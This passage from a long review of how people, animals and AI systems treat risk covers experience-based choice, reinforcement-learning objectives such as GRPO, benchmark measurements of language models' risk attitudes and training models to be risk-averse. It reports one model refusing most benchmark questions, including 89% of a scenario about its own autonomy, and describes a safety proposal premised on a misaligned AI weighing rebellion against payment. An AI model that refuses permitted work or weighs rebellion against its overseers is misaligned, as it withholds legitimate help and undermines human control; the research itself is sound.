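Suppose a student thinks she can tell when a gamble will lose. On three quarters of the rounds she estimates the chance of losing at 5% and gambles, and on the rest she estimates it at 65% and takes the sure loss instead. Her average estimate is 20%, which is too high, yet she gambles 75% of the time, which looks like underweighting. Her average estimate and average choice seem to contradict each other, but on every round she makes the better choice given her estimate.

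Szollosi and colleagues ran three experiments with 40, 132 and 240 people. Each experiment had 120 rounds, and people gave estimates from round 41 onward. When people both chose and gave estimates, the averages were the same as Barron and Yechiam's. Szollosi and colleagues also tested whether each person's estimates changed with the number of rounds since the last rare outcome. In the second and third experiments, the estimates of 23% of people were best described as unaffected by this gap. For another 26%, estimates changed steadily as the gap grew, typically upwards, and for 51% they followed a curve, such as a rise and then a fall. Choices showed a matching pattern, the wavy recency effect known from earlier experiments.

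For 83% of people, higher estimates of the rare outcome went with fewer choices of the gamble. Someone in this group could still gamble more often than her estimates justify. For example, she might gamble when her estimate is 40% and take the sure loss when it is 60%, although the sure loss is the better option whenever the estimate is above 15%. In Barron and Yechiam's second study, students who gave higher estimates also gambled less, with a correlation of −0.48. The studies differ mainly in how they explain the remaining mismatch between how high people's estimates are and how often they gamble.

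People's memories were more accurate than their predictions. At the end of the second and third experiments, Szollosi and colleagues asked how many times the rare outcome had appeared. The correct answer was 18, and the averages in the three payment conditions were between 14.6 and 15.5, or a probability of 12% to 13%. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations between 8 and 13, so the average is a poor guide to how well any one person remembered. Still, people generally did not remember the rare outcome as more frequent than it was, although they overestimated it when predicting what would happen next.

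The estimates also depended on what people were paid for. They were highest when people were paid only for their choices, lower when they were also paid for accurate estimates, and lowest when they were paid only for accurate estimates and made no choices. People paid for both also gambled more often than people paid only for choices, though the difference was significant only in the third experiment. Asking people to report carefully may therefore change the choices that their reports are compared with.

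To learn how people weight probabilities, it is better to compare their choices with how often they remember the rare outcome occurring than with their predictions. If most people remember the rare outcome at about its true frequency but choose as if it were rarer, the distortion arises between memory and choice. But if they are trying to predict each outcome when they choose, a fitted weighting curve describes their predictions rather than a fixed attitude to a 15% chance.

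### Learned options against described options

People can also treat an experienced value differently when the alternative comes with a description. Garcia, Lebreton and colleagues tested this in nine experiments, published in 2023 as *Experiential values are underweighted in decisions involving symbolic options*. *Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making*, a short account of the study, compares the task with choosing between a film by a favourite director and an unfamiliar film with excellent reviews. According to the common currency hypothesis, the brain puts experienced and described values on a single scale, so comparing them should be no harder than any other comparison.

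The participants first learned about abstract symbols that won or lost a point with different probabilities. They then chose between a learned symbol and a pie chart that showed the chance of winning. In these hybrid choices, they gave far too little weight to what they had learned. The experiments controlled for poor learning, forgetting and lack of incentive.

Pioger, Garcia and Palminteri (2025), in *Experiential value neglect is robust to changes in learning architecture*, repeated the experiment three times with 100 people each time. They used eight symbols and eleven pie charts, and showed people the outcomes of both options during learning. For each symbol, they estimated which pie chart a person would choose as often as the symbol, then plotted that pie chart's chance of winning against the symbol's true chance of winning. A slope of 1 means the person values the symbols at their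 true chances of winning, and a slope of 0 means she ignores the differences between them.

Suppose a person's slope is 0.5 and her line crosses the diagonal at 50%. She treats a symbol with a 90% chance of winning as if it had a 70% chance, so she would choose a pie chart showing 75% over it. The symbol is worth 0.8 points on average and the pie chart 0.5, so she would earn 0.3 points less on average by choosing the pie chart. She also treats a symbol with a 10% chance as if it had a 30% chance, so she would choose it over a pie chart showing 25%.

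Pioger and colleagues compared the slope in hybrid choices with the slope in choices between two symbols. In the first experiment, the hybrid slope was lower by 0.16 to 0.30 (95% interval) after people learned the symbols in fixed pairs. People can learn which symbol to pick in each fixed pair without learning what either is worth, so the experimenters also had people learn the symbols in all possible pairs. The difference was about the same (0.18 to 0.32).

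In the other two experiments, the outcomes during learning were sometimes shown as pie charts instead of numbers, so that learned and described options used the same format. The difference was between 0.09 and 0.20 with pie charts and between 0.14 and 0.26 with numbers. The format had no significant effect on the difference in a statistical model.

Pioger and colleagues suggest that people neglect the symbols because retrieving their values from memory takes effort, whereas the pie chart is in front of them. None of the three experiments varied that effort, but an experimenter could do so by showing some people a record of each symbol's past outcomes when they choose. If the effort of retrieval causes the neglect, the record should bring the slope close to 1.

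Incomplete learning could also make the two slopes differ, even if people compare all options on one scale. Suppose a linear learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the value of an even chance of winning or losing a point. After 14 draws, its Q-values have on average moved 77% of the way to the expected values. It therefore values a symbol with a 90% chance of winning the same as a pie chart showing 81%, and its slope in hybrid choices is 0.77. In choices between symbols, its slope is 1, because all the values have shrunk by the same factor and a 90% symbol still matches only another 90% symbol. The difference of 0.23 lies within both intervals from the first experiment.

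The participants chose the better symbol more often than chance during learning, but this does not rule out incomplete learning, since they only need to know which symbol is better, not its exact value. More learning trials should bring the hybrid slope closer to 1 if the learned values are still changing, but not if people neglect values they have already learned. The original study's controls for poor learning make incomplete learning a less likely explanation.

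Hwang and Chung (2025), in *Reproduction report of Garcia et al. (2023)*, reanalysed the original study and reproduced most of its statistical and model-based results. They also fitted the models by two other methods. They could reproduce all the results on which the main conclusion depends, including the points at which choices split evenly. Their report checks the analysis, so it doesn't test the explanation any further. The new evidence that the effect is reliable comes from Pioger and colleagues' 300 participants.

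Of the four causes of a mismatch, the pie chart is an example of other information, but it affects the choice instead of the report. The value that choices reveal for a learned option then depends on which alternative the experimenter offers. An observer would face the same problem when measuring certainty equivalents by offering stated sure amounts. The certainty equivalents of good and bad lotteries would be too close together, and the observer might conclude that the learner overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones.

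### Ratings that share the bias of choices

Reports and choices can agree with each other but both differ from the average reward. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, ran eight experiments with 500 people in total. In the first, 50 people learned about ten symbols in four sets. The symbols' average rewards were 14 and 50 points in one set, 14, 32 and 50 in another, 14 and 86 in the third, and 14, 50 and 86 in the fourth. After each choice, people saw the outcomes of all the symbols in the set. After learning, they chose between all possible pairs of symbols without feedback.

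The experiments compared ordinary learning with a rule called range normalisation. Under this rule, the learner rescales each reward R by the lowest and highest rewards in the set before learning from it:

normalised reward = (R − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

A reward of 50 becomes 1 in a set that runs from 14 to 50, but only 0.5 in one that runs from 14 to 86. A learner that followed this rule exactly would prefer the symbol that gives 50 on average in the narrow set to the symbol that gives the same average in the wide set. It would also be indifferent between the best symbols in the two sets, although one gives 50 and the other 86.

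People's choices fell between those of a learner that normalises rewards by their range and those of an ordinary learner. They chose the symbol worth 50 less often if it came from the set that also had a symbol worth 86. But they chose the symbols worth 86 more often than the symbols worth 50 that had been the best in their sets, which a learner with fully normalised rewards would not do. They also chose the middle symbols almost as rarely as the worst ones, so Bavard and Palminteri added a nonlinear weighting to the normalisation rule.

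They also asked people to rate the symbols, and the values inferred from these ratings closely matched those inferred from choices. Palminteri (2021), in *Context-Dependence Induces False Memories of Economic Values*, reports a similar result from seven experiments with 100 people each. The remembered values showed partial range adaptation whether people made choices or gave ratings.

The distortion depends on how people encounter the options. *Choice Architecture Induces Distortions in Economic Values* describes three experiments in which people overvalued options that had been the best in their learning context. The bias disappeared when people learned about the options in all possible combinations. Both memory tests in the study gave the same results.

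Ratings and choices show the same bias, and one change in the learning phase removes it from both. This would be unexpected if they came from separate sources, so the simplest explanation is that the bias lies in the learned values themselves. A report can therefore accurately describe a learned value even when that value is wrong about the average reward.

*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* offers another explanation for such preferences. People may choose an option because they have often chosen it before, whatever they think it is worth. The paper reanalyses six earlier datasets, including two of Bavard and Palminteri's experiments with 100 people each. In some of the sets, people could not choose the best option during learning, so they repeatedly chose the second best. If repetition affected only choices, ratings should not show the bias. The agreement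 between ratings and choices is evidence against this, but repetition could also make an option seem more valuable, which would change both ratings and choices.

Range normalisation also affects whether learning produces linear utility. Within one set of options, the formula is linear, so a learner that averages normalised rewards has linear utility and linear probability weighting there. But the slope differs between sets. An observer who mixed options from several sets would find that twice the reward is not worth twice as much, and might fit a single curve to several straight lines.

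### Values that outlast a want

Animals can't report what they want, but an experimenter can change it by feeding them. Suppose a rat learns while hungry that pressing a lever for food is worth 5, but the food is worth only 1 once the rat is full. If another action is worth 2, the rat should stop pressing as soon as it is full. A Q-value learner would continue, because its Q-value for pressing is still 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would press the lever 14 times before that Q-value fell below 2.

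Psychologists call this kind of test devaluation. In the strict version, the animal receives no food during the test, so it can't learn how little the food is now worth. In 1992, Balleine reported such a test with rats that had to press a lever and then open a flap to reach the food. Rats trained while hungry still pressed the lever often when they were full, but did not open the flap. Rats trained while not hungry pressed the lever slowly when they were tested hungry, but opened the flap often.

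The rats opened the flap according to what they wanted at the time, but pressed the lever according to what the food had been worth to them during training. An observer who recorded only the lever presses would conclude that the full rats still valued the food highly.

Direct experience can update the stored value. In an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they didn't press the lever more than they pulled the chain. But rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did press the lever more. A Q-learner whose state included thirst would show the same result, since it would still need to experience sugar water in the thirsty state before its values changed.

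Not all learned behaviour lags in this way. Robinson and Berridge taught rats to expect a squirt of unpleasantly salty water when a small metal stick appeared, and the rats came to avoid the stick. The researchers then gave the rats injections that made them crave salt strongly, which they had never done before. When the stick next appeared, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it. A table of stored values can't explain this, because the rats had only bad experiences of the stick. They must have combined their expectation of salt with their new need for it.

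Hathaway, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied devaluation to risky choices in *Audiovisual cues must be predictable and win-paired to drive risky choice*. The rats chose between four holes that paid sugar pellets or caused a time-out. Two of the holes paid more pellets per win but brought longer and more frequent time-outs, so rats earned less from them overall. Different groups of rats trained on six versions of the task, with lights and sounds on wins, losses, both, neither or a random half of the trials. The cues grew more complex with the size of the win in one version and simpler in another.

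After training, 126 of the rats could eat as many pellets as they wanted for an hour before doing the task again. This should make extra pellets matter less to them without changing the length of a time-out. Among rats that preferred the risky holes, those trained without consistent cues on wins changed their choices, while those trained with such cues did not. The cues may have made the stored preference less sensitive to what the rat currently wanted.

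The evidence for this difference is limited because few rats preferred the risky holes. In each version without consistent cues on wins, only one to three such rats took the test, so Hathaway and colleagues had to combine the rats from these versions. The difference was significant for an overall score of risk-taking (p = 0.01) but marginal for the choices among the four holes (p = 0.06). Hathaway and colleagues also saw signs of a change in the version where the cues grew simpler as wins grew larger, but the study may have been too small to detect it reliably.

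Results in people are mixed. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reviews experiments in which a cue associated with a reward makes people more likely to take an action that earns the same reward. In many studies, this effect did not change after the reward lost its value. In one experiment framed as a stock market, making a currency worthless weakened the effect, but doubling the value of another currency did not strengthen it. Watson and colleagues proposed that people can use an explicit strategy in such tasks because the values are abstract. If so, the experiments may measure people's reasoning about the new values more than the values they had learned.

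### Whether the report or the choice is wrong

When a report and a choice disagree, an observer can't tell which is wrong without comparing both to something else. In Barron and Yechiam's experiments, the true frequency of the rare outcome was 15%, so estimates of 21–27% were too high. But both options had the same expected value, so students lost nothing on average whichever they chose. Their choices show only that they were not indifferent. In a hybrid choice between a 90% symbol and a 75% pie chart, however, preferring the pie chart costs money.

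In a field study by Barron and Yechiam, behaviour seemed to fit the facts better than belief did. In 2002, they asked 85 Israeli students about the suicide bombings of the previous two years. One group rated how cautious they were on different days, and the other rated the chance of an attack, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Average caution rose from 2.58 after a day without an attack to 3.56 after a fatal one, while the average rated chance of an attack fell from 3.52 to 2.21.

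Over the 700 days, an attack was almost twice as likely on the day after an attack as after a day without one, although the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.06). On that evidence, the students were right to be more cautious but wrong to think an attack less likely. However, the caution ratings were also reports, since nobody observed what the students did. People may also be more cautious because they are frightened, without thinking the risk has risen.

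Devaluation supports the opposite reading, since the full rat's lever presses are good evidence of what it learned but a poor guide to what it wants. Whether a choice or a report is misleading therefore depends on whether an observer wants to know how often an outcome occurs, what value the agent learned in training, or what the agent wants now. An attitude to risk that comes from learning is part of that learned value, so choices are more direct evidence of it than reports, provided that the alternatives don't introduce new information and habit doesn't determine the choice.

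### Language models that describe their trained choices

Unlike experimenters who study people, developers can train a particular preference into a language model and then ask the model about it, so they know the correct answer.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned language models on examples of risky economic decisions. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The examples showed choices but did not describe an attitude to risk. When the researchers asked the models about themselves, without showing them the examples again, the models described themselves as risk-seeking.

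In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report preferences in more detail. They fine-tuned two models to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light in a flat matters compared with quiet surroundings. The models could then report, with some accuracy, the weights they had learned. Random weights make this a better test than asking about ordinary preferences, because a model can't answer correctly just by knowing what people usually want in a flat.

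Both studies used supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. They bear on whether a model's reports match its trained choices, but not on whether learning from reward leads to linear utility or probability weighting. Supervised training doesn't average rewards when it updates the model. If the examples always take the riskier of two options with the same expected value, a model that imitates them will be risk-seeking because the developers chose those examples.

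A direct test would use reinforcement learning. Developers could give two options meaningless names, then reward the model with 10 points on 10% of the times it chose the first and a fixed number of points whenever it chose the second. They would vary the fixed amount to find where the model chose both options equally often. A learner that averages rewards should be indifferent near 1 point. They could then ask the model what the first option is worth.

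If the model chose as if the option were worth 1 point but reported that it was worth 1.5, the report could reflect text in its training data about how people value lotteries. The developers could check this by asking the same question of a copy that had not received the rewards. If that copy also answered 1.5, the rewarded model's answer would not be evidence of anything it had learned from reward.

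Plunkett and colleagues also trained models to report their weights more accurately. The improvement carried over to decisions the models had not been fine-tuned on, so they had learned more than a set of answers about particular products. But the same kind of training could teach a model to describe its choices falsely, and a correct report after such training may be memorised. To test for memorisation, developers could fine-tune the model's choices again with new weights, without further training on reports. The model should then report the new weights if its reports depend on its current preferences, but the old ones if it memorised them.

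## Trained AI systems: their objectives and measured risk attitudes

A learner that averages its rewards can still learn to avoid risk with money. Suppose developers ask a language model to choose between a sure $40 and a 50% chance of $100, and give it a reward of 1 for taking the $40 and 0 otherwise. The model earns the most reward by taking the $40 every time. Its choices would then look risk-averse about money, even though it treats reward linearly. Evidence from a training objective that a system is linear in reward therefore doesn't show that it is linear in the money or other resources a prompt describes. Tests of the finished model can provide evidence about its attitude to those resources.

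### Rewards that lose their size

Early Atari agents learned from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. Such an agent values a 20% chance of 100 points at 0.2 and a 30% chance of 1 point at 0.3, so it prefers the second, although the first has an expected value of 20 points. Clipping, like any function applied to the reward, leaves the agent's probability weighting linear.

The same reasoning applies if developers pass a reward model's scores through a curve that levels off, such as 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose one style of answering scores 0 or 4 equally often, and another always scores 2. The average scores are equal, but after the transformation the first style averages 0.74 and the second 0.88, so training would favour the second. If every answer to a prompt has a fixed score, the curve doesn't change which answer is best.

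### Right-or-wrong rewards

Developers also train language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward on a question is p, the probability that the model answers it correctly. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms increase the average over questions of a function h(p), which differs between algorithms but always rises with p.

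Each algorithm draws a question, samples a group of answers from the model and gives each answer a weight. It then changes the model to make answers with positive weights more likely. REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method from the theory section, uses the reward as the weight. Rejection sampling learns only from the correct answers. To get the weight, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

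The slope of h at p determines how much weight the algorithm gives a small improvement on a question. For GRPO, h(p) is close to 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), or 1 divided by the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward. The table gives the slopes for very large groups.

| Algorithm | h(p) | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 2 | 10 |
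| Rejection sampling | ln p | 2 | 100 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance | ln[p/(1 − p)] | 4 | 101 |

The differences are much smaller in small groups. With eight answers per question, Davis and Recht's exact formula gives GRPO a slope of 1.9 at p = 0.5 and 2.6 at p = 0.01, so the hard question counts 1.4 times as much as the easier one instead of five times. At p = 0.01, 92% of groups contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from these groups because all their rewards are equal.

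These functions resemble probability weighting, but p is the model's own success rate, not the chance of a prize in an option it could choose. If the model can attempt a question by a method that works 60% of the time or one that works 50%, every increasing h ranks the first method higher, as expected value does. Probability weighting changes choices by changing how the chance of a prize trades off against its size, and here every prize has the same size.

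The choice of h matters when a change to the model improves its success rate on one question but lowers it on another. Suppose the rate rises from 1% to 5% on a hard question and falls from 50% to 44% on an easier one. The average success rate falls, so the change lowers REINFORCE's objective. The arcsine function rises by 0.25 on the hard question and falls by 0.12 on the easier one, so the change raises the objective of GRPO with large groups. With the logarithm, the net gain is even larger.

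Davis and Recht point out that a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would have the same best solution under any of these functions. They see no reason to prefer any of them to p itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also contrasts the success rate with its logarithm, the direct analogue of the usual objective in supervised training.

### Random rewards of different sizes

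GRPO's division by the standard deviation can affect how a model chooses between a lottery and a sure reward if the rewards are random and differ in size. Suppose the model samples two answers, one choosing a 10% chance of 10 points and the other a certain 1 point. With only two rewards, the division turns the higher one into a weight of +1 and the lower one into −1, however far apart they are. The lottery gets −1 nine times out of ten, so on average training moves the model away from it, even if the prize is 1,000 points.

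The problem persists in a group of eight answers, four for the lottery and four for the sure point. The lottery answers have an average weight of −0.56, although both options have an expected value of 1. A win raises the group's standard deviation as well as the reward, which limits the win's weight. The average stays negative however large the prize is.

When groups are very large, the standard deviation hardly varies between them, so the learner again approaches risk neutrality. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation also avoids the distortion. For right-or-wrong rewards, Davis and Recht's result holds at any group size, so GRPO still favours the method with the higher success rate. The distortion therefore matters only for tasks in which the same choice can, by chance, bring rewards of several sizes.

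### Objectives that include risk

Some developers train models for an objective other than average reward. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) aims to improve a model's results on difficult prompts by using conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. On the prompts with the lowest rewards, the resulting model had a higher average reward than the models it was compared with, including one trained on human feedback in the ordinary way.

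The risk-averse method fixes the share of worst outcomes before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes the risk level an input to a single model and tests the model at levels not used in training. Both methods change how much bad results count in training, but this does not imply that the finished model would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100.

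A designer can also put both of prospect theory's curves, the utility curve and the probability weighting curve, into the objective. In *A Prospect-Theoretic Policy Gradient Algorithm for Behavioral Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Lepel and Barakat (2025) apply them to the total reward of an episode. If both curves are straight, the objective is the ordinary expected total reward. Otherwise the Bellman equation does not hold, and the best policy may need to depend on past events and include randomness in its choice of actions.

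Randomness can help an agent that has linear utility and weights probabilities by prospect theory's median curve. Suppose it can take a 10% chance of 100 points or a 90% chance of 26 points. The first is worth 0.186 × 100 = 18.6, and the second 0.712 × 26 = 18.5. If the agent flips a coin to choose, it has a 5% chance of 100 points and a 45% chance of 26. The rank-based formula gives this mixture a value of 20.7, higher than either option, because the curve heavily overweights the 5% chance. An expected-value learner would always take the 90% chance of 26 points.

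Lepel and Barakat show that, with linear probability weighting, the agent's policy needs only the state, the time and the total reward so far as inputs. If utility is also linear or exponential, it doesn't need the total reward. They derive a policy-gradient method for the full objective and test it on traffic control and electricity management. The designer must supply the utility and probability-weighting curves, so a trained agent that follows them is evidence that the optimisation works, but not that learning from reward produces such curves on its own.

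### Even chances of money and tokens

To measure a language model's attitude to money, researchers usually describe a gamble in a prompt and ask the model to choose. The model gets no reward for its choice, and the dollars exist only in the text. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested nine models this way. In their basic task, a model chose either a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, or a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times and estimated the certainty equivalent.

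Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent of a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure is effectively risk-neutral. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that chooses the gamble over 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 has an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5.

The same models were less risk-neutral about large sums of money. Mikaelson and colleagues offered them gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value. The table shows how far the certainty equivalent fell below the expected value.

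| Model | Shortfall at $10 | Shortfall at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | At most 4% | At most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

At the highest stakes, Sonnet 5 would accept a sure $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall was 8% of the gamble's $10 million expected value. A weight of 0.42 on the 50% chance of $15 million, close to prospect theory's median estimate, would explain that shortfall. But a fixed weight, or a fixed power function for utility, would produce the same percentage shortfall at every stake. The shortfall grows with the stakes, which suggests a utility curve that bends more at larger amounts or a rule that depends on the stakes.

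Some models' choices also depended on who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in both cases, and Sonnet 5's was 9.50 and 9.48. A single utility curve for tokens can't describe a model whose choices change with the recipient, although a user may want them to change.

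Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more risk-neutral because they more often calculate the expected value and act on it. Earlier OpenAI models came closer to neutrality when they could see all the sure amounts together or reason before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. But lack of arithmetic isn't the main difference between generations, because when older models chose the option with the lower expected value in more realistic scenarios, most had stated an expected value and then chose based on details of the scenario instead. Between two generations of OpenAI models, the share of sampled answers that followed expected value without discussing the scenario rose from 35% to 93%.

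Opus 5 is an exception to this trend and was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it managed a teachers' pension fund and had to choose between a 6% annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 wrote that the gamble had the higher expected return, but took the 6% because a shortfall would hurt pensioners more than a surplus would help them. This reasoning assumes concave utility in money and does not require any distortion of probability. However, a model's written reasoning may not determine its choice.

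Opus 5 also gave the least consistent answers of the four frontier models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested for stability. In their results, its certainty equivalent varied by 0.31 tokens between repeated runs, compared with at most 0.03 for the others, although they describe it as the most stable. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

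### Utility curves fitted to choices and ratings

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) fitted prospect theory to nine models' choices between sure amounts and even-chance gambles of up to £12. Five of the models took the gamble on 94–99.9% of trials when it had the higher expected value, and on at most 10% when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, most models usually took the sure amount. Estimates of the loss multiplier λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people.

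Some models did not follow expected value. GPT-4o mini took the gamble on 54% of the trials in which the gamble had the lower expected value, and Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled even when the gamble had the higher expected value. No utility model fitted Llama's choices well, so the fitted parameters are weak evidence of how Llama values money.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each win or loss would feel. When a model rated one amount at a time, its ratings were far more curved than its choices. The ratings from GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 had exponents of about 0.16 to 0.20, so a £10 gain was rated only about one and a half times as high as a £1 gain. When these two models rated all the amounts in one prompt, the exponents rose to 0.87–0.98. The models' parameters were the same in both tests, so the curvature of the isolated ratings can't be a fixed property of the trained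 models.

Both studies used only even chances, so neither can show whether a model's probability weighting has prospect theory's inverted S. A model could weight a 50% chance correctly and still overweight a 1% chance. To find out, researchers would have to give current models lotteries with many different probabilities.

### Why studies of current models disagree

In a different task, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, and all twelve were risk-averse. One example is a choice between 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. A risk-neutral agent always takes the portfolio with the higher expected return. An agent that values a portfolio at its expected return minus k times its variance prefers the first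 portfolio when k is above 2.3.

The models had to answer with a single token, a unit of text such as the letter A. A model chooses a token by applying softmax to internal scores, so for models with public parameters, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly instead of estimating them from many choices. The ranking of the portfolios was fairly stable, but the strength of preference was not. Moving an option within the list or adding a third, clearly worse portfolio could change the option's score.

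The format may explain some of the disagreement with Mikaelson and colleagues. A model that answers in one token can't write out a calculation, and mentioning portfolios may evoke advice about prudent investing. In Mikaelson and colleagues' investment scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse, although both were close to risk-neutral in nearly all the other scenarios. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) also reports that, when expected values are equal, models take more or less risk depending on how the scenario is worded.

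Later stages of training can make models more cautious too. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest increased risk aversion. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2–8% fall in its appetite for risk. Such training may use reinforcement learning, but the caution could come from what the reward favours rather than from a nonlinear treatment of it.

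A cautious choice may also reflect a belief that the danger is high. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates this belief from risk attitude by measuring both a model's perceived risk and how cautiously it acts. At the same level of perceived risk, some models acted more cautiously than others. Stating the odds partly controls for differences in belief, but in realistic scenarios a model can assume risks that aren't stated.

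### Outcomes listed in a prompt

A prompt can state a gamble's odds or list its past outcomes, as in a person's decision from experience. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared the two formats in reasoning models and conversational models. The reasoning models chose similarly in both formats, and their choices were largely unaffected by the order of the options or by wording about gains and losses. The conversational models chose very differently in the two formats and were sensitive to order and wording. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the difference between the two kinds of model.

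A list of outcomes in a prompt does not change the model's parameters. If the list contains one win of 10 points in ten draws, a reasoning model can count the draws and calculate an average of 1 point. It can then choose as a Q-learner with a learning rate of 1/n would, without updating a stored value after each outcome. The similarity between formats is evidence that these models can do the arithmetic, but it doesn't show how they would value an option after reinforcement learning had rewarded them for choosing it.

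### Training a chosen attitude to risk

Developers can also train a model to follow a chosen utility curve. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards several levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) also trained models towards set utility functions, including prospect theory's. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers worked better than training models to imitate example answers, and instructions in the prompt mostly failed to produce the same change in new cases.

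Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that, for safety, developers should train AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. If such a system turned out to have harmful goals, it might accept a modest payment to cooperate instead of attempting a rebellion that would probably fail. For example, a risk-neutral system would require at least $100,000 to give up a 10% chance of $1 million, whereas a sufficiently risk-averse one would accept far less.

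Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, train models towards the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is a change in the agent's resources in dollars. An even chance of $100 is then worth a sure $38. An even chance of $1,000 is worth only $69, and so is an even chance of $1 million, because the curve is almost flat beyond a few hundred dollars. A 10% chance is never worth more than $10.54, whatever the prize. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because adding the same amount to every outcome does not change the choice.

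Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen models and two Gemma models. Each model learned to produce the words that a copy of itself would be likely to produce with a description of a risk-averse character in its prompt. The researchers wrote 12 versions of the description and did not use a reward for good choices. The training prompts described open-ended decisions and left out the menus of numerical gambles that they used for testing.

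The Gemma models came close to matching the copy that had the description in its prompt, but the Qwen models improved much less on the standard menus. The ranking changed when Dhoot and colleagues altered the format, such as by placing the choice in a longer document or asking the model to divide a budget freely. The best versions of the Qwen models chose the target option on 90% and 95% of these items, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the menus. For Gemma, training on the menus worked at least as well. The Qwen figures come from the best of 12 versions, so they may overstate the method's usual advantage.

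Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, found that in Qwen3-8B and several other models, risk aversion learned from small gambles can carry over to enormous ones. They conclude that it doesn't yet do so consistently enough to be a reliable safeguard.

High-stakes tests may also be easier than they look. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test items, the first option has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise pays $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of the same loss and otherwise pays $890,000. Under the target utility function, losing $70,000 is so bad that the size of the gain is irrelevant. A model that picks the option with the smaller chance of a large loss would answer correctly without having learned that function.

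Dhoot and colleagues tested the degree of risk aversion with gambles close to the point of indifference. The trained Gemma-4-31B was too cautious on every one. The training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards to later ones.

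## Inferring a person's values from choices and feedback

An AI system that acts for a person has to estimate what she wants, usually from her choices or from her judgements of its work. This requires a model of how her values lead to her choices. The simplest model assumes that she maximises expected value, perhaps with random noise. If she learns faster from bad surprises than from good ones, a system using this model can misjudge her values however much data it has.

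### One prize, several estimates

Suppose a system is estimating how much a prize is worth to a person, and the true value is 10 points. It offers her an even chance of the prize and finds the smallest guaranteed number of points she would accept instead. Bad surprises count double for her (k = 2 in the earlier formula), so she values the chance at 3.33 points. If the system assumes linear weighting, it divides 3.33 by 0.5 and infers that the prize is worth 6.67 points. If it then chose for her between the prize and 8 points, it would take the points, although she would prefer the prize.

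More choices at even odds would only make the system more confident in the wrong answer. Choices at other odds reveal the error, because the system infers that the prize is worth 5.26 from choices about a 10% chance of winning it and 9.09 from choices about a 90% chance. The prize's worth shouldn't depend on the odds of winning it, so the difference shows that the model is wrong.

The pattern of the drift is also some evidence of its cause. The table shows what the same system would infer about two other people who value the prize at 10 points. One has linear probability weighting and a utility exponent of 0.63, which gives the same estimate at even odds. The other has linear utility and prospect theory's median weighting curve for gains.

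| Probability of the prize | Inferred worth if k = 2 | Inferred worth if utility is curved | Inferred worth with prospect theory's weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
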